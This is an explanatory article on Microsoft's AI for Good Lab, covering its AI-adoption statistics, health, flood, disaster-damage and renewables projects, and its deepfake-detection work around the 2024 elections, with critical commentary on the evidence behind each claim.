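# Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and its deepfake detection work

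## What the lab is and where it sits in Microsoft

The AI for Good Lab is a research group at Microsoft that applies machine learning to problems in health, humanitarian relief and the environment, usually with outside partners. Microsoft founded the lab in 2018 and calls it the AI for Good Research Lab on some of its pages. Juan M. Lavista Ferres, a corporate vice president and Microsoft's chief data scientist, cofounded the lab and directs it. Since 2024 the lab has also worked on AI-generated media, meaning images, video or audio that a generative model made in whole or in part. It has built tools to detect such media, initially for elections. It has also tested how well people recognize AI images and helped assemble a dataset for testing detection tools.

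Lavista Ferres joined Microsoft in 2009, according to the company's biography, to work on its Experimentation Platform, where he designed randomized controlled experiments. In these, a company shows one version of a product to a random group of users and another to the rest, so that a difference in behaviour probably comes from the product rather than the users. He also led a unit in the data-mining team of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Before Microsoft, he spent six years at the Inter-American Development Bank, using data to assess programmes to reduce poverty and inequality in Latin America and the Caribbean.

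One of his team's first AI projects was on sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. The results appeared in medical journals, including *Pediatrics*. According to Stanford HAI's short biography, *Juan Lavista Ferres*, this early success led the team to widen its focus. In an interview with Microsoft, Lavista Ferres says the project also taught him that most of the world's AI experts work in technology and finance, and that organizations working on social problems can seldom afford them. He describes the lab as a way to fill that gap.

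### How the lab works

The lab provides data scientists and computing power to partners, who bring the problem, the data and local knowledge. In Kenya, for instance, a health charity, a university and the health ministry each contributed expertise to a model that forecasts malnutrition. In the forum post *AI For Good Lab*, octalita (2023), a Microsoft employee, calls it an "applied research and data visualization lab" and lists satellite and sound recordings among the data that partners supply. The post also mentions "data only available to Microsoft", which matters for the lab's figures on AI adoption.

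The lab has branches in Redmond, New York, Abu Dhabi, Nairobi, Strasbourg and Uruguay, where Microsoft staff work with local researchers. Some projects start with open calls for proposals, and the organizations the lab selects receive cloud-computing credit and technical help. Microsoft also pays for open datasets in languages with little digital text through its LINGUA initiative.

Microsoft says the lab has undertaken more than 350 projects, but that count doesn't measure their impact. When asked how he measures impact, Lavista Ferres said the definition varies by project and comes down to whether people's lives improved, so outsiders have no common measure for adding up the results. The lab's fullest account of its own work is a 2024 book, *AI for Good: Applications in Sustainability, Humanitarian Action, and Health*, which Lavista Ferres wrote with William Weeks, Microsoft's director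 of AI for Health, and other researchers. Semafor's *A guide to applying AI to real world problems*, an interview about the book, mentions chapters on monitoring whales from space and on the social networks of giraffes.

### Its place in the company

Microsoft lists the lab as a group on its research site, in *AI For Good Lab* (2020), and also presents it on the corporate-responsibility pages about the company's charitable and environmental work. Both carry the same quotation from Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, who also wrote the foreword to the 2024 book. This shows sponsorship at the top of the company but does not establish who the lab reports to. Microsoft's biography of Lavista Ferres lists his titles but not the executive he reports to.

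A different unit, the Office of Responsible AI, sets the rules for Microsoft's own AI products. Microsoft set up the office in 2019. It maintains the Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements for product teams, and reviews uses of AI that the company classes as sensitive. Microsoft describes the lab's job as applied research with partners, and does not say the lab can write those requirements or approve or hold back a product. The lab's work on detecting fake images is therefore not evidence about the safeguards on Microsoft's own image generators.

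Lavista Ferres also directs the AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft calls its think tank. The institute funds research fellows and has published a book on AI and education, *Degrees of Change*. It also issues Microsoft's reports on how many people use AI, using the lab's measurements.

### Counting the world's AI users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the lab's method. They estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI, in 147 economies, as a product of three numbers:

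AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first number comes from telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the user opts out. Misra and colleagues keep only users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month and look for visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Microsoft's own Copilot. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the 90 minutes cover all tracked activity, not just AI use. Someone who tried a chatbot once in the period can therefore count the same as someone who uses one all day.

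The researchers blend a country's figure with the global average when few of its users share their data, as in parts of Europe. Suppose a country's opt-in rate is half the global rate, 40% of its observed users use AI, and the global average is 20%. Each number gets half the weight, so the estimate becomes 30%. This reduces noise in the data, but it also moves the estimates for unusual countries closer to the global average.

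The researchers get the second number by estimating PCs and tablets per working-age person, then rescaling the estimates so that the country with the lowest estimate gets 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1. The number is therefore closer to a relative index of access than to a measured share of people with a computer.

The third step adds phones. The researchers multiply the desktop estimate by the country's general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, add the two shares, and subtract an overlap for people who use both. If 10% use AI on a desktop and the ratio is 1.5, the mobile share is 15%, the overlap is 1.5% (10% of 15%), and the total is 23.5%. The overlap assumes that desktop and mobile use are independent. Misra and colleagues concede that they are probably correlated, which would make the total slightly too high. They also concede that it is hard to validate the larger assumption,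 that AI use divides between phones and computers as other web use does. That assumption matters most in countries where people mainly go online by phone, including many poorer ones.

The main figures come from two Microsoft reports, *Global AI adoption in 2025* (January 2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (May 2026). Microsoft released another quarter's results on 21 September 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

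| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 28.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 33.0% |

The United Arab Emirates led the ranking in the first quarter of 2026 with 70.1%, while the United States, where much of the technology originates, ranked 21st. Microsoft interprets the table as showing a widening divide between the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the two groups' rates have grown by similar proportions. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's at the end of 2025 and 1.78 times in the second quarter of 2026.

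Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* compares AI with electricity and argues that the remedy is coordinated work on infrastructure, skills and language. The best support for the infrastructure part comes from Misra and colleagues, who looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among the 111 with enough data for their own estimates. On average, 9% of working-age people in those 15 economies use AI, against 17% across all 111. Among people with internet access, however, the rate is 23% in the 15 economies and 20% in the rest. The researchers conclude that the main barrier is access, not lack of demand. But the people already online in a poor country may be its richer and better-educated ones, in which case the next to connect would use AI less. Misra and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that new users may differ in digital skills. Microsoft also stands to gain from the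 investment it recommends, because it sells cloud computing and AI services.

Single-country figures need more care than the world totals. Data is sparse for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and the researchers give countries with too little data a regional average. Burundi, Ethiopia and six neighbours all have the same figure, 6.37%. Dividing that figure by Burundi's very small online population implies that 55% of its internet users use AI, a higher rate than Norway's, which is almost certainly an artefact. To check the whole method, the researchers compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and with other rankings, and found broad agreement. A survey that asked people in many countries the same question would be a stronger test. Our World in Data, a site that charts global statistics, republishes Microsoft's numbers, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

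### How generation and detection work

The lab also works on detecting deepfakes, which are AI-generated media that impersonate a real person, for instance by putting one face on another body, matching lip movements to new words, or cloning a voice. An AI-generated image of an invented landscape is not a deepfake in this sense, because it impersonates nobody. Some writers use "deepfake" for any deceptive AI media, though a detector that does well on swapped faces may do badly on landscapes.

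Two types of generator, the models that produce such media, matter most here. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The first turns random numbers into images, and the second receives a mixture of these and real photographs and estimates which are real. Training repeatedly adjusts the first network to produce images that the second mistakes for photographs, and the second to make fewer mistakes, until the fakes are hard to tell from photographs. GANs produced many of the early synthetic faces. Most current image tools rely on diffusion models. Engineers add known amounts of random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, usually guided by a written description.

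Either process can leave statistical traces, such as faint repeating patterns or unnatural noise, and a detector is a model that picks them up. Its developers collect real and generated examples, label each one, and train the network to output a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate that a file is generated. With the label *y* set to 1 for generated files and 0 for real ones, a common measure of error is

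−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is small when *p* is close to the label and grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. Training reduces the average error over all the examples. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the network picks up traces of generation. If every real photograph in the collection is a compressed file and every generated one is not, compression alone separates the two groups, and the detector will score well in the laboratory and fail outside it.

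Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. A low threshold catches more fakes but produces more false positives, which are authentic files wrongly called AI-generated. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare fakes are. If 100 of 10,000 images are AI-generated, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real images will flag 95 fakes and 495 real images, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. In an election, a false alarm could discredit a genuine recording.

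Generalization is a detector's ability to work on generators and conditions absent from its training data. It is hard because different generators leave different traces. A detector trained only on GAN images may miss the output of a diffusion model, and each new generator can cause the same problem. Social networks also shrink and recompress uploads, which can erase the faint patterns a detector relies on. A score on familiar, clean files is therefore a poor predictor of performance on a clip that has passed through several phones.

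Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from and how it was edited, which a camera or editing program attaches under an open technical standard called C2PA. Each record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the content, so software can check whose key signed the record and whether the file still matches it. Unlike detection, this doesn't require guessing from pixels or having seen the generator before. But a screenshot can strip the record, and most files never had one, so a missing record proves nothing. A valid record also confirms only the file's history, so a real photograph with a false caption passes. Detection remains the fallback for the many files without credentials.

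## What its health, humanitarian and climate projects have shown

Most of the projects below produced models that were accurate on data kept out of training, and partners have used the results of some. Their papers report no measured benefit to people. Measuring that would require a comparison with what would have happened without the project.

| Project | Test of accuracy | Use by a partner |
|---|---|---|
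| Sudden infant death | None: a statistical study of past records | No tool to deploy |
| Eye disease in premature babies | Small comparison with specialists | None reported |
| Flood maps | Benchmark of 43 floods | Kenyan agencies, 2024 |
| Malnutrition forecasts | Later months of clinic data | System under construction with Kenya's health ministry |
| Building damage | Mostly visual checks of images; one independent study | Maps delivered after 31 disasters |
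| Wind and solar sites | Labelled sites and national statistics | None reported |
| SPARROW wildlife stations | None reported | None reported |

### Smoking and sudden infant death

The early work on infant deaths searched official records for risk factors. *Maternal Smoking Before and During Pregnancy* (Anderson, Lavista Ferres and colleagues, 2019) analysed US data on 20,685,463 births and 19,127 sudden unexpected infant deaths from 2007 to 2011. Rapaport, a journalist who covered the study, reported that information on the mother's smoking was available for about 12.4 million of the births and nearly 11,000 of the deaths.

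HealthDay News (2019) reports the main result: the odds of a sudden death were 2.44 times as high if the mother smoked during pregnancy, after the researchers adjusted for other differences in the records. Smoking a single cigarette a day doubled the risk, which then rose steadily up to 20 a day. Mothers who quit had 23% lower odds than those who continued, and those who cut down had 12% lower odds.

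These are associations, and women who smoke may also differ in income or drinking. The researchers acknowledged that both could distort the results, according to The Hospitalist. Anderson and colleagues estimated that smoking in pregnancy accounts for 22% of such deaths in the United States "if we assume causality". Smoking was already an established risk factor, so the study mainly added detail on dose and quitting. That detail is not settled, as Hudson and Muraca (2026), who examined US births from 2017 to 2021 in *Maternal smoking behaviour during pregnancy*, still call the effects of timing, intensity and quitting understudied.

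### Eye disease in premature babies

In retinopathy of prematurity, blood vessels grow abnormally in a premature baby's retina, and without timely treatment the baby can go blind. Few places have enough specialists to screen for it, and the usual cameras are expensive. In *AI-Enabled Screening for Retinopathy of Prematurity in Low-Resource Settings*, Ortiz, Patiño and colleagues (2025) tested a smartphone kit that costs about $1,000, roughly a hundredth of the price of the usual camera.

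An examiner dilates the baby's pupils and films the retina through a magnifying lens. Software samples frames from the video and crops them to the circle of the lens. One neural network selects the clearest images, and a second estimates the probability of disease in each. During training, the researchers penalized missed cases more heavily than false alarms. In the comparison with doctors, a baby counted as positive if any of the selected frames, usually three, looked positive.

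The study enrolled 512 babies in Mexico and Argentina, of whom 151 had the disease. The researchers held back 456 videos for testing and obtained good images from 82.5% of them when they sampled every fifth frame. But they compared the model with doctors on only 50 videos. Sensitivity, the share of babies with the disease who test positive, was 93.3% for the model and 73.3% for the consensus of three specialists. Specificity, the share of babies without the disease who test negative, was 55.2% for the model and 75.9% for the specialists.

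The model's lead in sensitivity is based on very few babies. The percentages are consistent with the model identifying 14 of 15 sick babies and the doctors identifying 11. The published 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity, 86.4% to 100%, looks too narrow. It matches a calculation based on all 50 babies, although only those with the disease count toward sensitivity. For 14 of 15, a standard exact interval runs from about 68% to nearly 100%.

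The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they judged isolated frames, while the reference diagnosis came from specialists who had seen whole videos. The result therefore doesn't show that the model beats a specialist who examines the baby.

Ortiz and colleagues propose using the model as a filter, so that specialists see only the babies likely to need them. Suppose a hospital screens 100 babies and 30 have the disease, about the same share as in the study. At the reported rates, the model would refer about 59 babies, 28 with the disease and 31 without it, and would miss two who have it. Specialists would do about 40% fewer examinations. The study did not track whether the method saved any baby's sight. In *FYAI*, a 2025 Microsoft interview, Lavista Ferres said the lab was still working on the tool.

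### Flood maps from radar

Clouds often hide floods from ordinary satellite cameras. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night because they send out their own microwaves. Still water reflects these away from the satellite, so the water looks dark in the image. Misra, White and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Global Floods with 10 Years of Satellite Radar Data*, trained a neural network to compare two radar images of the same place and mark areas that had come to look like water. They used hand-labelled images of floods in Pakistan and Greece. They then ran the model on images from October 2014 to September 2024 and removed likely false alarms in places such as deserts, steep slopes and frozen ground.

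The researchers tested the flood-detection model on Kuro Siwo, an outside dataset in which experts had labelled radar images of 43 floods on six continents. Precision, the share of flagged area that was flooded, was 0.84. Recall, the share of flooded area that the model found, was 0.72. Their combined score was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the flood-monitoring service of Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme.

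Microsoft says the model found nearly three times more flood-prone area in Ethiopia than existing datasets. In the paper, the model adds 194% to the flood-prone area shown in two older satellite maps combined, which makes the total nearly three times as large. Some of the increase is surely real, because the older maps relied on sensors that cannot see through cloud. The maps also end in 2018 and 2021, before a large flood in November 2023. People with local knowledge told the researchers that many of the new areas made sense.

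It is harder to say how much of the increase is real. The map includes any spot where the model detected flooding at least once in ten years, so occasional errors accumulate. If each dry spot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in each image, and the errors were independent, about 26% of dry spots would be on the map after 300 images. The filters are meant to prevent this, but the Kuro Siwo test covers known floods and can't show how well they work over ten mostly dry years. Whether the extra area is real depends on the model's precision, but Misra and colleagues cite its recall as a reason for confidence. The model also found only 51% of the Ethiopian flood area in one older map and 21% of that in the other, so it complements those maps rather than replacing them.

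For the Kenyan floods of spring 2024, the researchers estimated that about 75,000 hectares of cropland, 2% of the national total, lay in or very near flooded areas. For this estimate they widened each detected flood area by 80 metres, a distance they chose because it best matched other sources on flood extent. The government's figure was close, at 68,000 hectares, but the two totals may include different fields. During the floods the researchers updated the map daily and worked with Kenyan agencies that used it, but they do not report which decisions it changed.

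The same data suggests that flooding worldwide grew by about 5% a year. But when the researchers left out the early years, in which many images lacked one of the two radar channels, the estimate fell to 2% a year and was no longer statistically significant.

### Malnutrition forecasts in Kenya

Kenya's health ministry plans its work on child malnutrition from past trends, without a statistical model. *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning* (Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses the previous three months of data to predict a sub-county's malnutrition rate one, three or six months ahead. The data are monthly reports from 17,324 health facilities in 320 sub-counties and satellite measurements of plant growth. The rate is the share of young children visiting clinics who are malnourished, and the model places it in one of five bands,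 from under 3% to at least 30%.

The best-performing method was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers trained it on data up to September 2022 and tested it on the following year. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case from a given band above a random case from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. When forecasting six months ahead, the model averaged 0.86 over the five bands. A simple average of recent rates, which stands in for the ministry's current practice, scored 0.73.

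In the worst-hit places the simple average already worked well, scoring 0.90 to the model's 0.98. The model helped most where rates were between 10% and 15%, scoring 0.78 to the average's 0.59. The gain came mainly from better use of past malnutrition rates, since adding the clinics' other indicators did not raise the overall score. With satellite data alone, the model scored 0.77, which could help where clinic reports are missing.

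The clinic data leaves out children who never reach a clinic, and a zero in it can mean either no malnutrition or no report. Surveys that weigh and measure children in their homes avoid the first problem. In *Predicting the burden of acute malnutrition in drought-prone regions of Kenya*, Checchi, AbuKoura and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of such surveys, covering 44,218 children in northern Kenya, and had only moderate success. They studied an earlier period and estimated current rates rather than forecasting future ones, so they did not test the lab's model. Their results suggest that forecasting what clinics will report is easier than estimating how many children are malnourished.

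Tadesse and colleagues were still building a system with the ministry to deliver the forecasts regularly. They write that someone will need to assess how the forecasts affect the national response.

### Damage maps after disasters

After an earthquake or storm, aid groups need to know quickly which buildings are damaged. Models trained on earlier disasters lose accuracy on new ones, because the damage, the landscape and the cameras differ. The lab therefore trains a small model for each event. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform that lets analysts train these models without writing code.

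In the main method, an analyst outlines some damaged buildings, intact buildings and background on a new satellite image. The platform trains a neural network on those labels and classifies every pixel in the scene. It then lays existing building outlines over the result and computes, for each building:

damage fraction = pixels classed as damaged ÷ valid pixels inside the outline

One round takes an hour or two. A faster method uses a pretrained vision model to turn each building into a list of numbers. The analyst labels a few buildings, and a simple classifier scores the rest in seconds. On a public dataset of past disasters, the faster method reached an AUC of 0.84 with 1% of the labels, compared with 0.77 for a conventional network using the same share. But the recent responses in Jamaica and Madagascar used the slower method, which the researchers have not yet tested the same way.

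| Place and event | Recall | Precision | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork, Mississippi, tornado, 2023 | 80% | 86% | Field data |
| Black River, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 | 96% | 82% | Visual reading of images |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 | 86% | 71% | Visual reading of images |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, cyclone, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | Visual reading of images |

A person reading the same kind of image can't see damage under an intact roof either, so the last three rows show agreement with an expert's reading of the image, not actual conditions on the ground. They also exclude buildings hidden by cloud, which made up 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in Black River.

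An independent study, *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025), found less favourable results. It checked the lab's map of the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, which predates the platform, against 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Specificity was 93.6%, but the map identified only 42.9% of damaged facilities (its sensitivity), which corresponds to three of seven. All three were hospitals, whose true condition the researchers had judged from satellite images. The map missed all the damaged dialysis centres, apparently four, for which the researchers had reports from the ground. Because the sample of damaged facilities is so small, the interval around the sensitivity runs from 10% to 82%. A map by Google had the same overall sensitivity.

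Some of the missed buildings had collapsed into rubble. When Ramachandran and colleagues used the share of damaged buildings in the surrounding area instead of single buildings, sensitivity rose to 71% and specificity fell to 87%. They concluded that such maps cannot yet replace inspections on the ground. Schroeder, of the medical aid group Direct Relief, still sees promise in the approach. In the group's *After disaster AI models support rapid understanding of health facility damage* (2025), he says it could show whether people can still reach pharmacies and doctors' offices.

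The disaster-mapping project has the longest record with partners of any of the lab's projects. Robinson and colleagues count 31 disasters since early 2023 and name the American Red Cross and the World Food Programme among the recipients of its maps. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, the lab obtained images at 9 a.m. Pacific time and delivered a map by 1 p.m., which is good evidence that it can produce maps quickly. The researchers don't estimate what the recipients did with the maps or what they would have done without them, so their account doesn't show whether help reached anyone sooner.

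### Wind farms, solar farms and wildlife

Global Renewables Watch is a world map of solar farms and onshore wind turbines, which the lab made with The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, and Planet Labs, a satellite company. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (*Global Renewables Watch*, 2025) took training labels from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. Many labels were misplaced or out of date, so the researchers repeatedly trained a model and dropped the solar labels it could not fit. They also added past false alarms to the training data and used a second model to filter out others. The final map has 375,197 turbines and 86,410 solar sites, with estimated construction dates going back to late 2017.

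The map is much better for wind than for solar. On test data, 91% of detected turbines were real and the model found 82% of those present. For solar sites, the figures were 51% and 20%. Yet the solar model found 80% of the labelled solar area, measured pixel by pixel, which suggests that it detects large farms and misses or merges many small ones.

The researchers' main result is that their estimates of solar capacity by country closely match those of the International Renewable Energy Agency, with an r² of 0.96. But r² measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so a map that found exactly half of every country's capacity would still score a perfect 1. The global solar total is 574.5 gigawatts too low, probably in part because the project aims only at sites larger than 10,000 square metres. The wind total is 181.4 gigawatts too high, perhaps because the researchers assumed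 a capacity of 3 megawatts for every turbine. Robinson and colleagues suggest using the map to supplement official capacity figures and to identify where new sites threaten nature, but they do not name any planner who has adopted it.

There is less evidence on SPARROW, a set of solar-powered stations that collect data on wildlife in remote places. Microsoft announced them at the end of 2024, and Lavista Ferres said in Microsoft's interview that the goal was to have them on every continent by the end of 2025. Meeting that goal would not show that the stations identify species correctly or help to protect them.

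### Measuring impact, and the case against "AI for good"

Lavista Ferres defines impact project by project, which is reasonable up to a point, because no single number can measure both eyesight and solar farms. But outsiders can hold the lab to a definition only if it publishes that definition before the results are in, along with a figure for what would have happened without the project. The papers above set no such targets for effects on people's lives. Outsiders can check accuracy, though, and the lab is fairly open about it. It has released the flood model with its predictions, the HASTE code and many of its damage maps, and the Turkish study shows what an independent team can learn from such data.

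Measuring benefit would be harder but still possible. Kenya's ministry could, for instance, run a randomized experiment like those Lavista Ferres once designed for Microsoft's products. It would give the forecasts to a random half of its sub-counties first, then compare malnutrition rates in the two halves a year later.

Critics also argue that corporate "AI for good" programmes win goodwill for businesses that do harm elsewhere. In Microsoft's case, they point to emissions from its data centres and its sales to oil companies. Microsoft responds that it has pledged to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and that it also helps energy companies move to cleaner sources. By its own accounting, however, its emissions have risen since it made the pledge in 2020.

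The lab's own computing can be a very small part of this. The researchers estimate that running the finished wind and solar models over the whole world cost between $281 and $2,014. But the critics' complaint is about Microsoft's main business, and a low computing bill for one map does not answer it. The map does not answer it either, because it counts turbines and solar farms without estimating any emissions it helped to avoid.

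## Detecting deepfakes in elections since 2024

On 16 February 2024, Microsoft and 19 other technology companies signed an agreement on AI fakes at the Munich Security Conference. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. Seven more signatories joined later, according to the conference. Three of the 27 are Microsoft and two companies it owns, LinkedIn and GitHub.

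The signatories made eight commitments for the rest of 2024, such as assessing the risks of their own models, looking for deceptive content on their platforms and telling the public how they dealt with it. The accord is voluntary and excludes research models and those intended mainly for business customers. That exclusion could cover some of the AI models Microsoft sells to other companies through its Azure cloud service.

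Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), a post for the signing, says that the AI for Good Lab and the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks foreign influence operations, would work on detecting deepfakes online. Microsoft would also give candidates a web page for reporting fakes of themselves, remove deceptive AI election content from its services, hear appeals, and publish an annual report on its policies with data on how it applied them. Brad Smith also recalls that the lab once spent less than $20 on computing time to make convincing videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, though he knows only a few words of either language.

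Microsoft had announced an earlier detector, Video Authenticator, in 2020. It looked for the blended edges of a deepfake and estimated the percentage chance that each frame had been manipulated, though the company expected deepfakes to defeat such methods eventually.

### From a report to a verdict

Smith described the lab's newer detector to the US Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 September 2024. According to Smith (2024), in *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, the lab was using image and video models it had built to judge whether AI had generated or manipulated a file. It had trained them on about 200,000 examples of AI-generated and real content, and kept making new samples with the latest generators.

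Smith did not say how many of the examples were real or which generators produced the rest, so the total is little help in judging how well the detector would generalize. Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under an EU code on disinformation, repeats the figure of 200,000 for the second half of 2024, although the lab had been improving the model.

Microsoft has explained only part of how it handled suspected fakes. MTAC's analysts could find them while following foreign operations, and others could report them on a page that took complaints around the clock. In a letter to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked the signatories about their progress, Microsoft (2024) said that candidates and their campaigns could report fakes of the candidate, and that any user could report AI-generated falsehoods about how, when or where to vote. In either case, the content had to be on a Microsoft service.

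The lab and MTAC then helped assess whether the content was synthetic. Microsoft does not say in the letter or the testimony whether every report went to the lab, what score counted as a fake, or who made the final decision.

Being AI-generated was not enough for content to be removed. Microsoft's policy banned AI media that deceptively faked a candidate's appearance, voice or actions, but the company told Warner that it would act against abusive content whether or not it was made with AI. Reviewers would use detection tools "as needed". In some cases, Microsoft could also call on its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings civil lawsuits and shares intelligence with governments.

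This process could address only a small part of the problem. LinkedIn bans political advertising and has its own models for detecting fake profile photographs, and Microsoft writes in its EU report that misinformation does not spread widely there. The page would have been little help to a candidate whose voice someone had cloned for a clip on X or WhatsApp.

AI detectors also cannot identify deceptive videos made without AI. The fakes with the largest audiences in Smith's testimony were staged videos from a Russian group. One, which shows supposed supporters of Kamala Harris assaulting a supposed supporter of Donald Trump, received at least five million impressions. Another falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run and reportedly drew more than two million views in a week. If actors performed such a scene on camera, a perfect detector would correctly find no AI in it, and a careless reader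 could take that result as proof that the event happened.

### The partnership with TrueMedia.org

The lab also contributed to a public tool. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, launched the nonprofit TrueMedia.org in January 2024 with money from Garrett Camp, a cofounder of Uber. In April, TrueMedia released a free detector for journalists and fact-checkers and signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to supply detection models, other tools, staff and data, which TrueMedia would use to train and evaluate its own models.

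TrueMedia combined its own technology with detectors from several companies to estimate the probability that a file was fake, so its results don't measure how well the lab's models worked. Etzioni told GeekWire that the tool was about 90% accurate across images, video and audio, but the article has no details of the test. TrueMedia later reported in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) that it had analysed more than 60,000 files in less than a year. At 90% accuracy, about 6,000 of those verdicts would have been wrong. The 90% figure also doesn't show how many errors were missed fakes and how many were false alarms about authentic recordings.

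Detectors in general may not have done so well on that year's fakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated in 2024 and found that leading detection models were much less accurate on them than on older test sets. Etzioni co-wrote the paper.

TrueMedia's published cases are anecdotes rather than tests. In one, the tool reported 100% confidence that a video contained AI-generated imagery. The video showed a Ukrainian security official claiming responsibility for the March 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall, and it was already a known fake when GeekWire reported the result. *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024), TrueMedia's announcement, instead describes the item as an audio clip of a defence minister. The announcement also lists a fake Bollywood endorsement of a party in India's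 election, and 41 "content farm" accounts whose 9,784 videos had drawn more than 380 million views.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against what it considers online censorship, accused TrueMedia of partisanship. It pointed out that several of the nonprofit's advisers came from institutions in the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition that tracked false claims about the 2020 US election. The group blames the coalition for suppressing conservative speech. It also objected to Microsoft's support for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

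The group's arguments are about associations, and it cites no clip that the tool misjudged. TrueMedia called itself non-partisan, which states an aim but doesn't answer the charge. A better answer would compare the tool's missed fakes and false alarms on clips that favour each party. Outsiders could attempt this because TrueMedia released its models and code in January 2025 (*Open source release*, 2025).

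TrueMedia closed its service the same month, partly because it was expensive to run, Etzioni told GeekWire. Researchers at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy have since taken over the technology. They plan to continue TrueMedia's work on deepfakes and false information, according to the announcement *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School*, which does not mention Microsoft. TrueMedia now offers a test version for text, images and audio on request.

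### What happened in the 2024 elections

Microsoft's executives gave much the same assessment throughout the year. NDTV's *No Significant AI Use In European Parliamentary Polls* carried a Reuters interview in which Smith said the company had not seen significant use of AI for disinformation in the European Parliament elections. In September he told the Senate that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared". After the US vote, Teresa Hutson, a Microsoft vice president, said that deepfakes had not significantly altered results but had made people less sure of what they saw online. GZERO Media's *Rebuilding post-election trust in the age of AI* reports that she called this the "liar's dividend", a term that usually refers to the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

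People outside the company broadly agreed about the results. Etzioni, who had warned of a "tsunami" of disinformation, told GeekWire that it did not come. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election. But it argued that AI disinformation had still damaged public information, citing robocalls that impersonated candidates. Before the New Hampshire primary, for instance, voters received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice.

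In its March 2025 report, Microsoft credited the accord with helping to limit the impact of AI fakes in EU elections, but it gave no data to support this. There would also be few effective fakes if propagandists found staged videos cheaper, or if voters were hard to persuade. To tell these explanations apart, Microsoft would need at least a record of how many fakes the signatories blocked and how far similar ones spread elsewhere.

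Galligan (2025), a Microsoft executive in Australia, wrote in *Protecting the polls in the era of AI and deepfakes* that voice deepfakes had been the most convincing and the hardest to detect in the 2024 elections, and that many fakes were authentic recordings with only a small part altered. McAfee, a security company that signed the AI Elections Accord along with Microsoft, had reached a similar view by September 2024, reporting in the accord's *Progress Update* (2024) that most deepfake videos relied mainly on AI audio to mislead viewers.

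The models that Smith described covered images and video, not audio. Microsoft's *News & features* page quotes a Politico article saying that the lab's engineers were also working on fake audio, but the March 2025 report still lists only image and video detection.

Short edits are difficult even for a detector that handles sound. Suppose a detector scores each second of a one-minute clip, giving 0.95 to fake seconds and 0.05 to real ones. If five seconds are fake, the average is

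(5 × 0.95 + 55 × 0.05) ÷ 60 = 0.125

and the clip passes as authentic at any ordinary threshold. The detector could instead raise an alarm whenever a single second looks fake. But if it wrongly flags 1% of real seconds, and the errors are independent, it would raise a false alarm on about 45% of authentic one-minute clips.

### What outsiders could check

Microsoft's letter to Warner and its progress update for the accord's website do not give the number of files the lab examined, fakes it found or mistakes it made. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the detector was used or whether its verdicts changed any decision.

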